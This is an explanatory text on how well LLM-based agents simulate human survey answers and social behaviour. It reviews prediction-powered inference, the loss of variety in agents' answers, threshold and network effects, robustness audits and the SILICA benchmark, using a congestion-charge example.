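Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested fine-tuning on two US panels. In one, people had reported everything they ate on two days. The team trained models on the first day's reports and predicted average calorie intake on the second. The predictions were off by 7.0%, compared with 7.6% for reusing the first day's reports.

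In the other panel, the target questions were new, as a question about a congestion charge would be in a city that has never had one. Models trained on people's earlier answers were off by 34% on whether Americans felt better off than their parents had been, and by 63% on how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. Picking answers at random gave errors of 2% and 62%. Random answers did well on the first question only because the true average was near the middle of the scale, but the comparison still shows how little the training helped.

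Other teams train models on data from experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, which its developers tested on participants and experiments they had left out of the training data. The paper argues that success on such tests does not justify replacing people in other studies, because a model that is accurate on the tested experiments can still make systematic errors on new ones.

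After fine-tuning a model on human records, a builder should also measure the spread of its answers again, because rewarding accuracy can reduce their variety, as it did in Ziaei's experiment.

### Correcting an average with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference avoids these problems because it doesn't require the agents to be accurate. Suppose the council surveys 500 randomly chosen drivers and finds that 38% would stop driving into the centre at the proposed charge. The analyst creates an agent with each respondent's profile, and 48% of these agents stop. Across her whole simulated population, 50% stop.

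The agents clearly overestimate the effect. But they also suggest that the 500 drivers are, by chance, slightly less likely to stop than drivers in general, because their counterparts are 2 percentage points below the other agents. The analyst adds part of that difference to the human result:

estimate = *Y* + *λ* × (*A* − *a*)

Here *Y* is the average among the surveyed people, *a* is the average among their counterparts, *A* is the average among all the agents, and *λ* is the weight she gives the agents. With a weight of one half, the estimate is 38 + 0.5 × (50 − 48) = 39%.

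If the people are a random sample, *a* equals *A* on average, so the added term is zero on average however biased the agents are. If every agent were 10 points more likely to stop, *A* and *a* would both rise by 10 and the estimate would not change.

The agents' usefulness depends on how much they reduce the luck of the draw. If there are so many agents that *A* has almost no sampling error, the variance of the estimate is

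(*σ*² − 2*λC* + *λ*²*s*²) / *n*

where *n* is the number of people surveyed, *σ*² is the variance among people, *s*² is the variance among agents, and *C* is the covariance between people's answers and those of their counterparts. This is smallest when *λ* = *C*/*s*². Since the correlation *r* is *C*/(*σs*), putting that weight into the formula gives

*σ*²(1 − *r*²) / *n*

A survey of *m* people without any agents has a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of people an ordinary survey would need for the same precision:

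*m* = *n* / (1 − *r*²)

| Correlation between people and their counterparts | What 500 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 521 |
| 0.5 | 667 |
| 0.7 | 980 |

The gain is slightly smaller when the number of agents is limited. For *N* additional agents, the software library ppi_py calculates the effective sample size as *n*(*n* + *N*) / (*n* + (1 − *r*²)*N*). With 10,000 additional agents and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 people give an estimate about as precise as 656 people would without agents.

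*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) builds studies around this idea. People provide the gold standard, agents serve as "potentially informative observations", and the researcher chooses how many of each to use based on their cost and how closely their answers correlate. If the agents turn out to be useless, their best weight is zero, and the researcher can still use the survey of people.

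### Why flattened agents add little

Flattening limits how far the correlation can rise. If agents vary only by group, with every lower-paid agent giving one answer and every higher-paid agent another, they can predict differences between groups but not within them. Their *r*² then can't exceed the share of the variance in human answers that lies between the groups.

In the congestion example with two pay groups, that share is 1/16. If the council asks 500 drivers what a trip is worth to them, adding agents of this kind can make the estimate as precise as a survey of at most 500 / (1 − 1/16) = 533 drivers. The council could get the same gain without a language model by weighting the survey answers to match the share of lower-paid drivers in the census.

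Exaggerated differences between groups don't lower this limit, provided the analyst uses the right weight. The best weight here is one third, which shrinks the simulated difference of £6 between the pay groups to the real £2. If she trusted the agents fully and set the weight to 1, her estimate from 500 people would be only as precise as one from 421 people without the agents, so she would do better to ignore them.

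More detailed personas raise the limit on how much agents can add to a sample of real respondents, but not by much if the personas predict people's answers poorly. In the European survey that Suchecki and Florès used, the persona explained 19% of the variance in people's answers, so adding agents whose answers depended only on it could make an estimate from 500 people at most as precise as one from 617.

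Real studies have shown similarly small gains. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska's team combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predictions by a language model, which raised the effective size of the human sample to at most 11,275. That implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the predictions and the human decisions. Better models may not raise this correlation much, because people are partly unpredictable.

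Krsteski and colleagues corrected their simulations with 100 human answers per question. With the best weights on the model's answers, average errors fell from 35–86% to 3–5%, but effective sample size rose by only 1–7% on average and by 14% at most. Nearly all of the accuracy therefore came from the human answers. On the Supreme Court question, the model's weight was only 0.05, so the corrected simulation was almost entirely a survey of 100 people. Setting the weight to 1 reduced the effective sample size in every case.

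When the team divided 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction, the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. An analyst can't use the same answers for both. A model fits the answers it was trained on unusually well, so using them for correction would underestimate its errors on everyone else.

Hullman and colleagues caution that by the time a researcher has enough human answers to measure the agents' errors reliably, she may have enough to do without the agents. For 500 drivers and a correlation of 0.2, the agents save the council 21 interviews. They are more worthwhile when each interview is expensive and the correlation is high.

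### Correcting a policy effect

To estimate a policy's effect, the analyst has to correct two averages, one for people who receive the treatment and one for people who don't. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) extends the method to randomised experiments, where the analyst corrects each average with the people in that condition. The two conditions can have different weights, since a model may predict behaviour well without a charge and badly with one.

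If the same people answer under both conditions, the correlation that matters is between each person's change and their simulated counterpart's change. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) point out in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that this can be very different from the correlation between the answers themselves. A model may correctly predict that porters with early shifts drive and office workers take the train, but not which porters would stop driving if the price rose.

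Flattening can limit this correlation too. In the earlier example, raising the charge from £6 to £8 made 15% of people stop driving but only 2.3% of agents. Even if every agent that stopped matched a person who also stopped, the agents would miss most of the people who did. The correlation could be at most about 0.36, so combining the agents with a survey of 500 people would give an estimate about as precise as surveying 575 people without agents.

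Whether the council wants an average or an effect, the people it surveys must be a random sample of the population the agents represent, or the analyst must be able to reweight them to match it, so volunteers from a cycling club would not do. The model also must not have learned from these people's answers. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* explains that more simulated data can't make up for broken assumptions, because even endless predictions would only give the analyst a very precise estimate of the effect on the language model, not on users.

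A correction for the whole population can also make the estimate for one group less accurate. When Krsteski's team shifted all the calorie predictions by the same amount, the error fell in six of the seven groups they checked but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. To decide on exemptions, the council would need enough lower-paid and higher-paid drivers in its survey to correct each group separately.

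### Why the correction cannot repair a simulated society

Prediction-powered inference corrects an estimate after the agents have answered, but as Krsteski and colleagues note, the answers themselves remain biased. This is harmless if the council only wants a survey average. In a simulated society, however, one agent's choice affects what other agents face next, so a biased choice can distort later ones.

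Suppose too few agents stop driving on the first morning of the charge. The simulated roads stay more crowded than the real ones would be, so some agents remember slow journeys and switch to the bus the next day. The analyst can use her survey to correct the count for the first morning or for day 30, but the correction doesn't change the traffic that the agents have already experienced and responded to.

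She could try to feed the corrected count back into the traffic software each morning, but the count doesn't show which drivers stayed at home, and so which roads are clear. To correct the second morning, she would also need to know what real people would do after the first, in traffic that exists only in the simulation. She would have to interview her 500 drivers again for every simulated day, and repeat this for each new version of the charge.

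Hullman and colleagues describe a related method that does alter individual predictions. The analyst uses the human sample to estimate the model's average error for each kind of person, then subtracts that error from the answer of every agent of that kind. This could correct the average for 58-year-old porters. But every porter with the same profile would get the same adjustment, so their answers would vary as little as before.

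The statistics also assume that each person is a separate observation, so a survey of 500 drivers provides 500 observations. But whether traffic settles down or swings back and forth after a charge is an outcome of the whole city, so one city provides a single observation however many residents answer the survey. To correct that prediction in the same way, the analyst would need a sample of real cities that had introduced the charge.

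## What happens when flattened agents interact

When agents answer separately, the error in the total is the sum of their individual errors. When they react to one another, a small error among individuals can fade or produce a completely different collective outcome. Taillandier and colleagues call this problem the "micro-to-macro validity gap" and warn that the limitations of individual agents may grow at the level of the society or produce an artificial consensus.

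### One threshold in a crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, so the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

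If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51. Newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

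Flattening changes far more than one threshold. If the agents had the right average but only a quarter of the real spread, as in the Singapore survey simulation, their thresholds would run from about 37 to 62, so nobody would break the first window.

For any set of thresholds, the share of people rioting at the next step is

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

where *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or less. The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied this to thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100. Beyond that it declined towards 50, because more and more people had thresholds too high for them ever to join.

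The same equation shows what happens when agents have the correct average of 25 and a quarter of the human standard deviation:

| Standard deviation, people | People who riot | Standard deviation, agents | Agents who riot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | 84 | 15 | 100 |

In the second row, the simulation fails to predict a riot that everyone joins. In the third, it overstates the riot because flattening has removed the people who would have stayed out. As with the congestion charge, the error can go in either direction.

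Granovetter lists strikes, migration and the adoption of birth control among decisions that could work this way. In the invented city, drivers might switch to the bus once enough of their colleagues have. Suppose their thresholds average 25% with a standard deviation of 12 points, and a free trial pass lowers every threshold by 5 points. The share of people on the bus would rise from 4% to nearly 100%. If the simulated agents' thresholds had the same average but a standard deviation of 3 points, the share would be zero with or without the pass, and the council would conclude that the pass does nothing.

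Thresholds in real crowds are less evenly spread. Granovetter also considered a city in which 1% of residents have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and drew crowds of 100 from it at random. Of these crowds, 37% contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% contain one person who starts and nobody who follows. About half the crowds stay quiet, even though a crowd that matched the city exactly would riot. An analyst who simulated one such crowd would learn little about the next.

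However, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in how people behave makes the collective outcome less sensitive to slight changes in the thresholds. This randomness might let a riot spread despite one missing person, but it is unlikely to start one in a crowd where every threshold is at least 37.

### Partisan agents on a simulated Twitter

Granovetter could choose the thresholds in his model, but in a simulated society, an agent's willingness to follow or copy others depends on its persona and how the language model processes it. A few sentences in the persona can therefore change the collective result.

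Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested this with personas built from randomly chosen respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. Each persona included demographics, interests, ideology and the problems the respondent considered most important. It also contained up to three layers of partisan statements:

- **Loves and hates**, such as "You love Democrats". The program added these for parties, people and organisations that the respondent had rated at least 90 or at most 10 out of 100.
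- **Party**, such as "You are a strong Democrat".
- **Vote**, such as "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020".

The team removed the layers one after another. Even with all three gone, an agent's persona could still describe it as "slightly liberal".

Each agent first answered a questionnaire alone. Then 500 agents spent 5,000 steps on a platform modelled on Twitter. At each step, an agent saw ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. If it reposted a post, it saw the author's short biography and follower count and decided whether to follow the author. The team ran each version ten times. The main results come from GPT-4o-mini and a feed that promoted posts from the other party, but three other models and a chronological feed gave consistent results.

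The questionnaire measured the gap between an agent's rating of its own party and its rating of the other one. The team compared this gap with the one among the respondents the personas were based on. They also compared the network with real Twitter connections among about 4,000 US state legislators, where 21.5% of connections crossed party lines.

| Partisan statements removed | Party-rating gap | Ties across party lines |
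|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points above the survey | Virtually none |
| Loves and hates | Matches the survey | Virtually none |
| Loves, hates and party | Below the survey | Republican agents near the legislators' rate |
| Loves, hates, party and vote | Below the survey | Democratic agents also near that rate |

Removing the loves and hates (second row) corrected the ratings but left the network as divided as before, so the total segregation did not come from interaction amplifying the 15-point exaggeration. With their full personas, all Democratic agents called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and all Republican agents said the same of Democrats. These judgments also hardly changed until the party label was removed. An analyst who adjusted her personas until the ratings matched the survey would still have ended up with a segregated society.

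No version matched every benchmark. With all three layers removed, 46% of Democratic agents said they would follow a Republican, whereas an older study of Twitter found that 33% of liberal users followed conservatives. The figures for Republican agents were closer, at 22% against 20%. The benchmarks are also imperfect, since one network consists of elected officials and the other of people who follow politicians. Michailidis and colleagues therefore use the removals to measure how much the result depends on the persona, and don't recommend any version as the correct one.

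The agents' public biographies mattered much less. The network remained divided when the team removed partisan statements only from the biographies. The segregation came mainly from how each agent was described in its own persona, rather than from what it could read about others.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is salience, or how prominent a topic is in a person's mind. Everyone surveyed answers questions about the parties, including people who rarely think about them. Each answer then becomes an instruction in the persona, present every time the agent makes a decision. A driver who once told an interviewer she opposed road charges could become an agent who avoids everyone who supports them.

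To test whether other interests would reduce political division, the team added "You love soccer" to half the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half. Political division did not change in any version. In versions with fewer partisan statements, the agents divided more over soccer, though never as sharply as they had over politics. This fits the salience explanation, because each remaining statement would have more influence. The team did not measure how much the respondents cared about either subject, so the result does not prove that explanation.

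### When the model chooses the friends

The agents on that platform formed their network during the simulation. Other simulations need a network before they start, and a language model can generate one. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) tested how realistic such networks are. Homophily is people's tendency to form ties with others like themselves.

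They sampled 50 personas to reflect the US population and had a model choose friends for each one in turn. They then calculated

cross-party ratio = share of ties that cross party lines / share expected if ties were random

A ratio of 1 means party makes no difference. An earlier study of Twitter found a ratio of 0.53, so ties between parties were 47% rarer than expected by chance. In the networks from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ratio was 0.34 when the model was shown the friendships formed so far and 0.18 when it wasn't. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio was zero, and the networks split into two separate pieces. In a simulation that used one of these networks, a rumour about the congestion charge that started among Democrats could never reach a Republican.

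A check of the network's general structure would have missed this. The better networks had realistic numbers of ties, and people with a friend in common tended to know each other, as in real life. Shuffling the demographics so that party was no longer correlated with race or religion did not remove the political divide.

Giving the personas hobbies and interests did not help either, because the model generated them from the same demographics. It assigned an interest in "social justice" to 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans. Chang and colleagues suggest that interests written by hand might work better, though they did not test this.

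The model exaggerated how much friendships follow political party but appeared to underestimate how much they follow race and religion. In a simulation on such a network, information would spread too slowly between parties and perhaps too easily between religious communities. The generated networks also varied less than real ones do, so the flattening affected whole societies as well as individuals.

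### Agents that agree too easily

When agents talk to each other, the usual error is the opposite one. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recruited Americans to discuss 107 controversial topics in 697 groups of four. Each participant privately rated a statement from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree), chatted with each of the other three in turn, and then rated the statement again. Participants wrote a short public post before each chat. The team created an agent for each person from that person's demographics, first rating and first post, and had the agents hold the same discussions.

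People's private opinions moved only slightly closer together. In the groups set aside for testing, the standard deviation within a group fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.34 among agents based on Llama 3.1 8B. The agents moved towards their partners' views more than people did. One participant firmly denied that mainstream news organisations do a good job and still called them "very biased" in the last round. The corresponding agent announced a "change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

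The agents' errors also accumulated in the experiment. Their opinions were less accurate when they responded to one another's messages than when they read the real participants' messages. Training the model on human discussions reduced the fall in standard deviation to 0.06, slightly less than the fall among people, but the trained agents still made larger errors when they talked to one another.

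Longer discussions can increase agreement. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) describes 362 debates between agents based on a small Llama model, with a neutral moderator and no instruction to reach consensus. Most ended with positions similar in meaning, and the positions were closer after seven rounds than after three. The similarity score compares agents only with each other, so it doesn't show how much closer people would have moved.

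Flattening can also begin before agents converse. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave 1,200 agents value profiles from the World Values Survey and ran about 4,000 conversations using three models. More than half the agents failed to express their assigned values from the start, while only 2–7% drifted from them over repeated conversations. By the end, many agents with moderate profiles had become traditional and focused on security, and some combinations of values that are rare among people had become too common.

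These results are easier to reconcile with Chuang's than they first appear. Atif and colleagues tracked broad values, each with three levels, while Chuang and colleagues tracked opinions on a single statement. Someone can change her mind about a road charge without becoming less traditional. An analyst should therefore measure the agents' views both before the first conversation and after the last. Otherwise, she can't tell which part of the error came from the conversations.

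### When every run agrees

Agents can also be so alike that the whole society does the same thing every time. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, recreated a laboratory market in which six traders predict the price of an asset over 50 rounds. Their predictions determine the price:

price = (average prediction + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone predicts 60, the price is 63 / 1.05 = 60, which is what the asset is worth. If everyone predicts 200, the price is about 193, so the overly optimistic forecast turns out to be nearly right.

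People produced a bubble, defined as a price above 300 for at least three rounds, in five of six markets. When all six traders in a market used the same language model, four of the 15 models tested produced a bubble every time, ten never did, and one did in some markets but not others. Traders based on the same model usually differed somewhat in their predictions, but those differences rarely changed whether a bubble formed.

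Such a simulation could give the same answer in twenty runs with one model and the opposite answer in twenty runs with another, so an analyst who used only one model might mistake consistency for reliability. When Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs. Models that had always predicted a price close to 60 began to follow the trend when others did.

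Mixing models restored some uncertainty about the outcome, but it does not make the traders a realistic sample of people, because their differences come from how developers trained the models. In a related trading experiment, *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that agents' strategies varied less than people's and that the agents showed only a muted tendency to form bubbles.

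Similar agents may also overreact together when conditions change. In *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), a simulation of how trust and cooperation develop, the agents' responses varied one-twentieth as much as those of real people. The agents became more active than people under favourable conditions and more passive under unfavourable ones. A council that tested a policy on them would probably overestimate its effect.

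### Why one society splits and another agrees

The agents on the simulated Twitter were too divided, and those in the discussion groups agreed too much. Several differences in the setup could explain this. On the platform, many personas came with a party and a list of enemies, and an agent could decline to follow the other side. In the discussion groups, the agents started with an opinion on one topic and had to talk to everyone. The Twitter study also measured ties between agents, while the discussion study measured their opinions.

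*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison, because its 991 simulations all used a similar platform and differed mainly in the agents' personalities. Most had 100 agents, who posted, replied and followed one another while discussing subjects such as gun control. Highly agreeable agents converged in their opinions, often on an extreme position, and one society ended up split 98 to 2 on gun control. Opinions spread out when the agents were highly neurotic, and one society split 51 to 49.

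The study also tested flattening directly by holding the average personality fixed and reducing the standard deviation of each trait to a third of its usual value. Agents' opinions became more alike, with their variance on a scale from −3 to 3 falling from 1.26 to about 0.5. Agents also had less contact with those who disagreed with them, as the share of replies between opposite sides fell from 16.5% to about 4%. These effects appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B but not in Qwen2.5-7B, and the study had no matching human society to show which model was most realistic.

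The drop in contact is only partly due to agents having fewer opponents to answer. The highly agreeable societies still had about 83% as many opposing pairs as usual. Their agents wrote more replies than usual, but only 25 of 598 went to someone on the other side, compared with 72 of 435 in the ordinary society. If simulated support for the congestion charge climbs to 90%, the analyst should therefore also count how often supporters and opponents talk to each other, because the remaining opponents may have heard the arguments and rejected them or may never have heard them.

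## Testing whether a result survives changes in the setup

In the congestion-charge example, 900 of the 10,000 agents stopped driving into the centre. The analyst had set up the simulation by making dozens of small choices that no theory of travel could settle, such as whether to write each persona as a paragraph or a list, and whether to mention driving before or after the bus. If another reasonable choice would have changed the result from 900 to 150, the council would be basing its charge on a formatting decision. A result is robust if it stays about the same under changes that should not matter.

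### Running the test

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, propose a five-step audit. The analyst states her claim, lists the choices that could affect it, and decides which alternatives to try and how much change she will tolerate. She then reports how far the result moved and limits her conclusion to the conditions she tested. She should set the tolerance before she sees any results, because once the effect has dropped from 900 to 700, it is easy to decide that 700 is close enough.

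She changes one thing at a time, and for each version she runs both copies of the city, with and without the charge. Here are some invented results:

| Persona layout | Drivers without the charge | Drivers with the charge | Policy effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 4,000 | 3,100 | −900 |
| Bullet list | 3,400 | 2,500 | −900 |
| Table | 4,000 | 3,850 | −150 |

The bullet list keeps 600 agents off the roads in both copies, so the policy effect doesn't change. The table leaves ordinary traffic unchanged but removes most of the effect. An analyst who compared only ordinary traffic would worry about the bullet list and miss the problem with the table. She should report both the sign and the size of the effect, since a charge can appear to work under every layout but have an effect six times larger under one than under another.

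Each version of the setup needs many runs, each with its own random seed (the number that starts the software's random choices). If the policy effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 150 drivers, the average of five runs has a 95% margin of error of about 186 drivers either way, and the average of thirty runs has a margin of about 56. Testing many versions also produces false alarms. A researcher who tests twenty changes at the usual 5% level should expect one to look significant even if none of them matters, so she needs to correct for the number of comparisons.

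Changing one design choice at a time can miss effects that depend on combinations of choices. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) reports 595 runs of a simulated social network with random combinations of seven design choices. The choice of language model mattered most overall, but some other choices mattered only in certain conditions. With 64 or 256 agents, showing agents their own earlier survey answers had no detectable effect on how often those who changed their minds joined the majority. With 1,024 or 4,096 agents, it raised that rate by 6 to 8 percentage points. A builder who tested this choice in a small pilot would have wrongly concluded that it didn't matter.

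Most robustness studies measure how an outcome changes, not how a policy effect changes. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It tests whether people do more on a social platform when an algorithm chooses the posts they see than when posts appear in chronological order. With a limit of 12 actions per turn, the algorithm seemed to make no difference, because nearly all agents were close to the limit. With a limit of 20, agents averaged 16.9 actions with one algorithm and 15.6 without it. But each agent saw only ten posts per turn, so even the lower figure was implausible. Instructions to behave more realistically cut activity to as few as two actions and shrank or erased the algorithm's effect. Whether the algorithm, which is the policy in this case, appeared to work depended on a limit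 that most such simulations set without testing.

### The same information in a different form

Removing partisan statements from personas changed the network on the simulated Twitter, but it also removed information about the agents. Changing a persona's layout keeps that information the same. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) followed up their call for audits with a larger study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, which measured how much layout matters in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

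Two agents played ten rounds, each with a persona describing a strategic player who wants to maximise its points. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written as a plain paragraph, but only 23.0% of the time when it was a descriptive bullet list with the same meaning. The largest difference in cooperation between any two layouts was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so an audit that used only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have missed most of the effect of layout.

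Interaction made GPT-5.2 more sensitive to layout. The same change of layout shifted its cooperation by an average of 27 points when it played against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates, compared with 75 points when two copies of the model played each other. Interaction also increased the effect in Claude and Gemini but reduced it in DeepSeek. Testing agents one at a time is therefore a poor guide to how sensitive the whole society will be.

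Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. When they rewrote the personas from bullet points into prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action, such as posting or replying, 99.7% of the time, so an analyst who counted posts and replies would have seen almost no change. But the agents chose the same agent to reply to or repost only 55% of the time, and they engaged more with those who held opposing opinions.

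Some changes in the setup should change the result. If buses run twice as often, for example, a congestion charge should keep more cars out, and a simulation that didn't show this would be suspect. In their earlier paper, Ye and colleagues varied how closely the network's starting connections followed agents' opinions. In the least divided network, 46% of interactions were between agents who agreed, compared with 54% in the other two. They call the claim that echo chambers form "scope-limited" because it holds only for some networks, and the claim that agents cooperate "implementation-sensitive" because it depends on layout. The other two possible verdicts are "robust" and "inconclusive".

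Changes in form can be hard to distinguish from changes in content. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the instructions describe cooperating as acting fairly and defecting as exploiting. Ye and colleagues class this wording as a change in how the same game is presented, but under the benchmark described below it counts as a change in content, because the words carry a moral judgement. An analyst who renames the congestion charge a "clean air contribution" faces the same question. Real drivers might also respond to the name, so she should use the one the council intends to use.

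Passing an audit once isn't conclusive. In the first paper, the echo chambers in GPT-5.2's simulations were sensitive to how many posts each agent saw, but not detectably to how often agents became active. In the follow-up, the reverse was true.

### Five games with known human results

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, combined robustness tests with human data in a benchmark called SILICA. He ran twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, through 9,115 simulations of five kinds of game:

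- **Prisoner's dilemma:** two agents play ten rounds with the payoffs described above.
- **Public goods:** four agents each get 20 points a round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each point in the pot pays 0.4 points to every player, so the group gains from contributions but each player does better by keeping the points.
- **Bargaining:** agents divide money in three one-off games, including the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing.
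- **11–20:** two agents each ask for 11 to 20 points and receive them, with a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other. The choices show how many steps ahead players think.
- **Naming:** 24 agents meet in random pairs and try to pick the same name from a list of ten.

For most of the human averages, Bin Tareaf counted a model as matching only if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from people lay within a preset margin. For public goods, the margin was 10 percentage points.

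| Outcome | People | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 20–50% | 0 of 12 |
| Public-goods contribution, first round | 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Public-goods contribution, final round | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Group agrees on a name | Always | 10 of 12, in most runs |
| Committed minority needed to change the name | 21–25% | 0 of 7 |

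The agents often behaved like people at first but not in later rounds. People contribute less to the pot as the rounds go by, but the agents' contributions rose in seven of the eleven models and stayed exactly the same in three. Under a hand-written rule that players contribute if others do, contributions fell from 48% to 7%, which is much closer to the human pattern. This is discouraging for a policy simulation, because the council wants to know what drivers do after a month.

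SILICA also includes something close to a policy, since agents in some runs could pay to take points away from others. This option raised contributions in the human experiment used as the benchmark. Among the agents, it had the opposite effect in four of the nine models where Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, significantly lowering final contributions.

Changes to the setup that only restated the same information significantly altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes in content did so in 56 of 111. The agents were therefore mostly sensitive to content, which is easier to defend, but some restatements had large effects. Swapping the order of the two listed actions reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and 40 in Llama 3.1. When personas appeared as a table instead of a sentence, groups of Phi-3 agents went from agreeing on a name in 90% of runs to never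 agreeing. Asking agents to reason step by step, which many builders would consider harmless, reduced Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 percentage points.

The models tested were fairly small, and most of the human benchmarks come from Western university participants. The results don't show how the strongest current models would perform, although the layout experiments with GPT-5.2 show that a more capable model can be just as sensitive.

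### Remembered experiments

Language models have been trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma, the ultimatum game and probably the congestion charges in London and Stockholm. An agent that behaves as people did in a famous study may be responding to its situation, or it may be repeating the published result, which researchers call contamination. To tell which, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that the well-known behaviour was no longer advantageous.

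In the ultimatum game, people often reject offers below about a third of the money, even though accepting would leave them better off. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting. An agent that follows the payoffs should now reject anything below 40, while one that repeats the human pattern would still accept 33 or 37. At first the test revealed little, because each model also made the offers, and seven of the nine never offered an amount to which these two kinds of agent would respond differently. Bin Tareaf therefore presented every model with fixed offers from 10 to 50.

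Rejecting an offer in the altered game paid 40 points, and only R1-Distill, the one model with special training in reasoning, switched from rejecting to accepting at that amount. Qwen3-14B raised its cutoff from 25 to 33, and two other models moved theirs in the wrong direction. Qwen3-32B had no cutoff in the ordinary game but had one at 30 in the altered game, which is close to the human figure and too low for the new payoffs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including one of 10 points.

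The altered prisoner's dilemma produced an even clearer sign of memory. In the usual game, players often defect in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but still defected in 32% of final rounds.

People did not play these altered games, so the test can show whether agents respond to incentives but not whether they respond as people would. The council's analyst could similarly add a version of the simulation in which the city pays drivers £8 to enter the centre. If simulated traffic still falls, the agents are probably repeating patterns from their training data about congestion charges.

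Other faults in the setup can also be mistaken for contamination. In the naming game, groups based on six models agreed on a name almost at once, and Bin Tareaf first concluded that they were recalling a known result instead of negotiating. But every agent had seen the ten names in the same order. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, seven of the eight models he retested still agreed every time, but they took about one and a half to two and a half times as long. An audit can find sensitivity only to the choices it varies, and his original set of variations did not include name order. He added it only after reading the transcripts.

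### When published results are run again

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, examined 42 published simulations and could fully assess 34. They set six conditions, whose initials spell PIMMUR. Agents should differ in background and values (profile), respond to one another rather than to totals supplied by the researcher (interaction), and carry their experiences forward (memory). The instructions should not dictate the result (minimal control) or reveal what the experiment is about (unawareness). Researchers should compare claims about people with data on people (realism). Only three of the 34 studies met all six conditions.

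To test unawareness, the team showed five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, the studies' instructions and asked what each experiment was about. The models answered correctly in 47.6% of cases. They also judged that 65.3% of the instructions steered the agents too much, but this figure is probably too high because the models sometimes counted an ordinary personality description as steering.

The team then repeated five studies with changes to the setup:

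| Subject | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Believers fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies | Agents inferred relationships from conversation | "Balanced" groups, such as three mutual friends, fell from 61% to 34% |
| Passing on a message | Removed an instruction to be accurate | The message changed faster |
| Following the crowd | Replaced a count of others' answers with a discussion | Agents changed their answers less often |
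| Making friends | Replaced friend counts with conversations | The network looked more like Twitter |

The fake-news result is the most damaging to the original study, because the instruction asked for the bias that the study reported. The gap between the two versions remained after small wording changes elsewhere in the prompts, so the instruction itself probably caused it. In the experiment on friends and enemies, agents that could recognise the setup cited the psychological theory behind it when they explained their choices, which is evidence of contamination.

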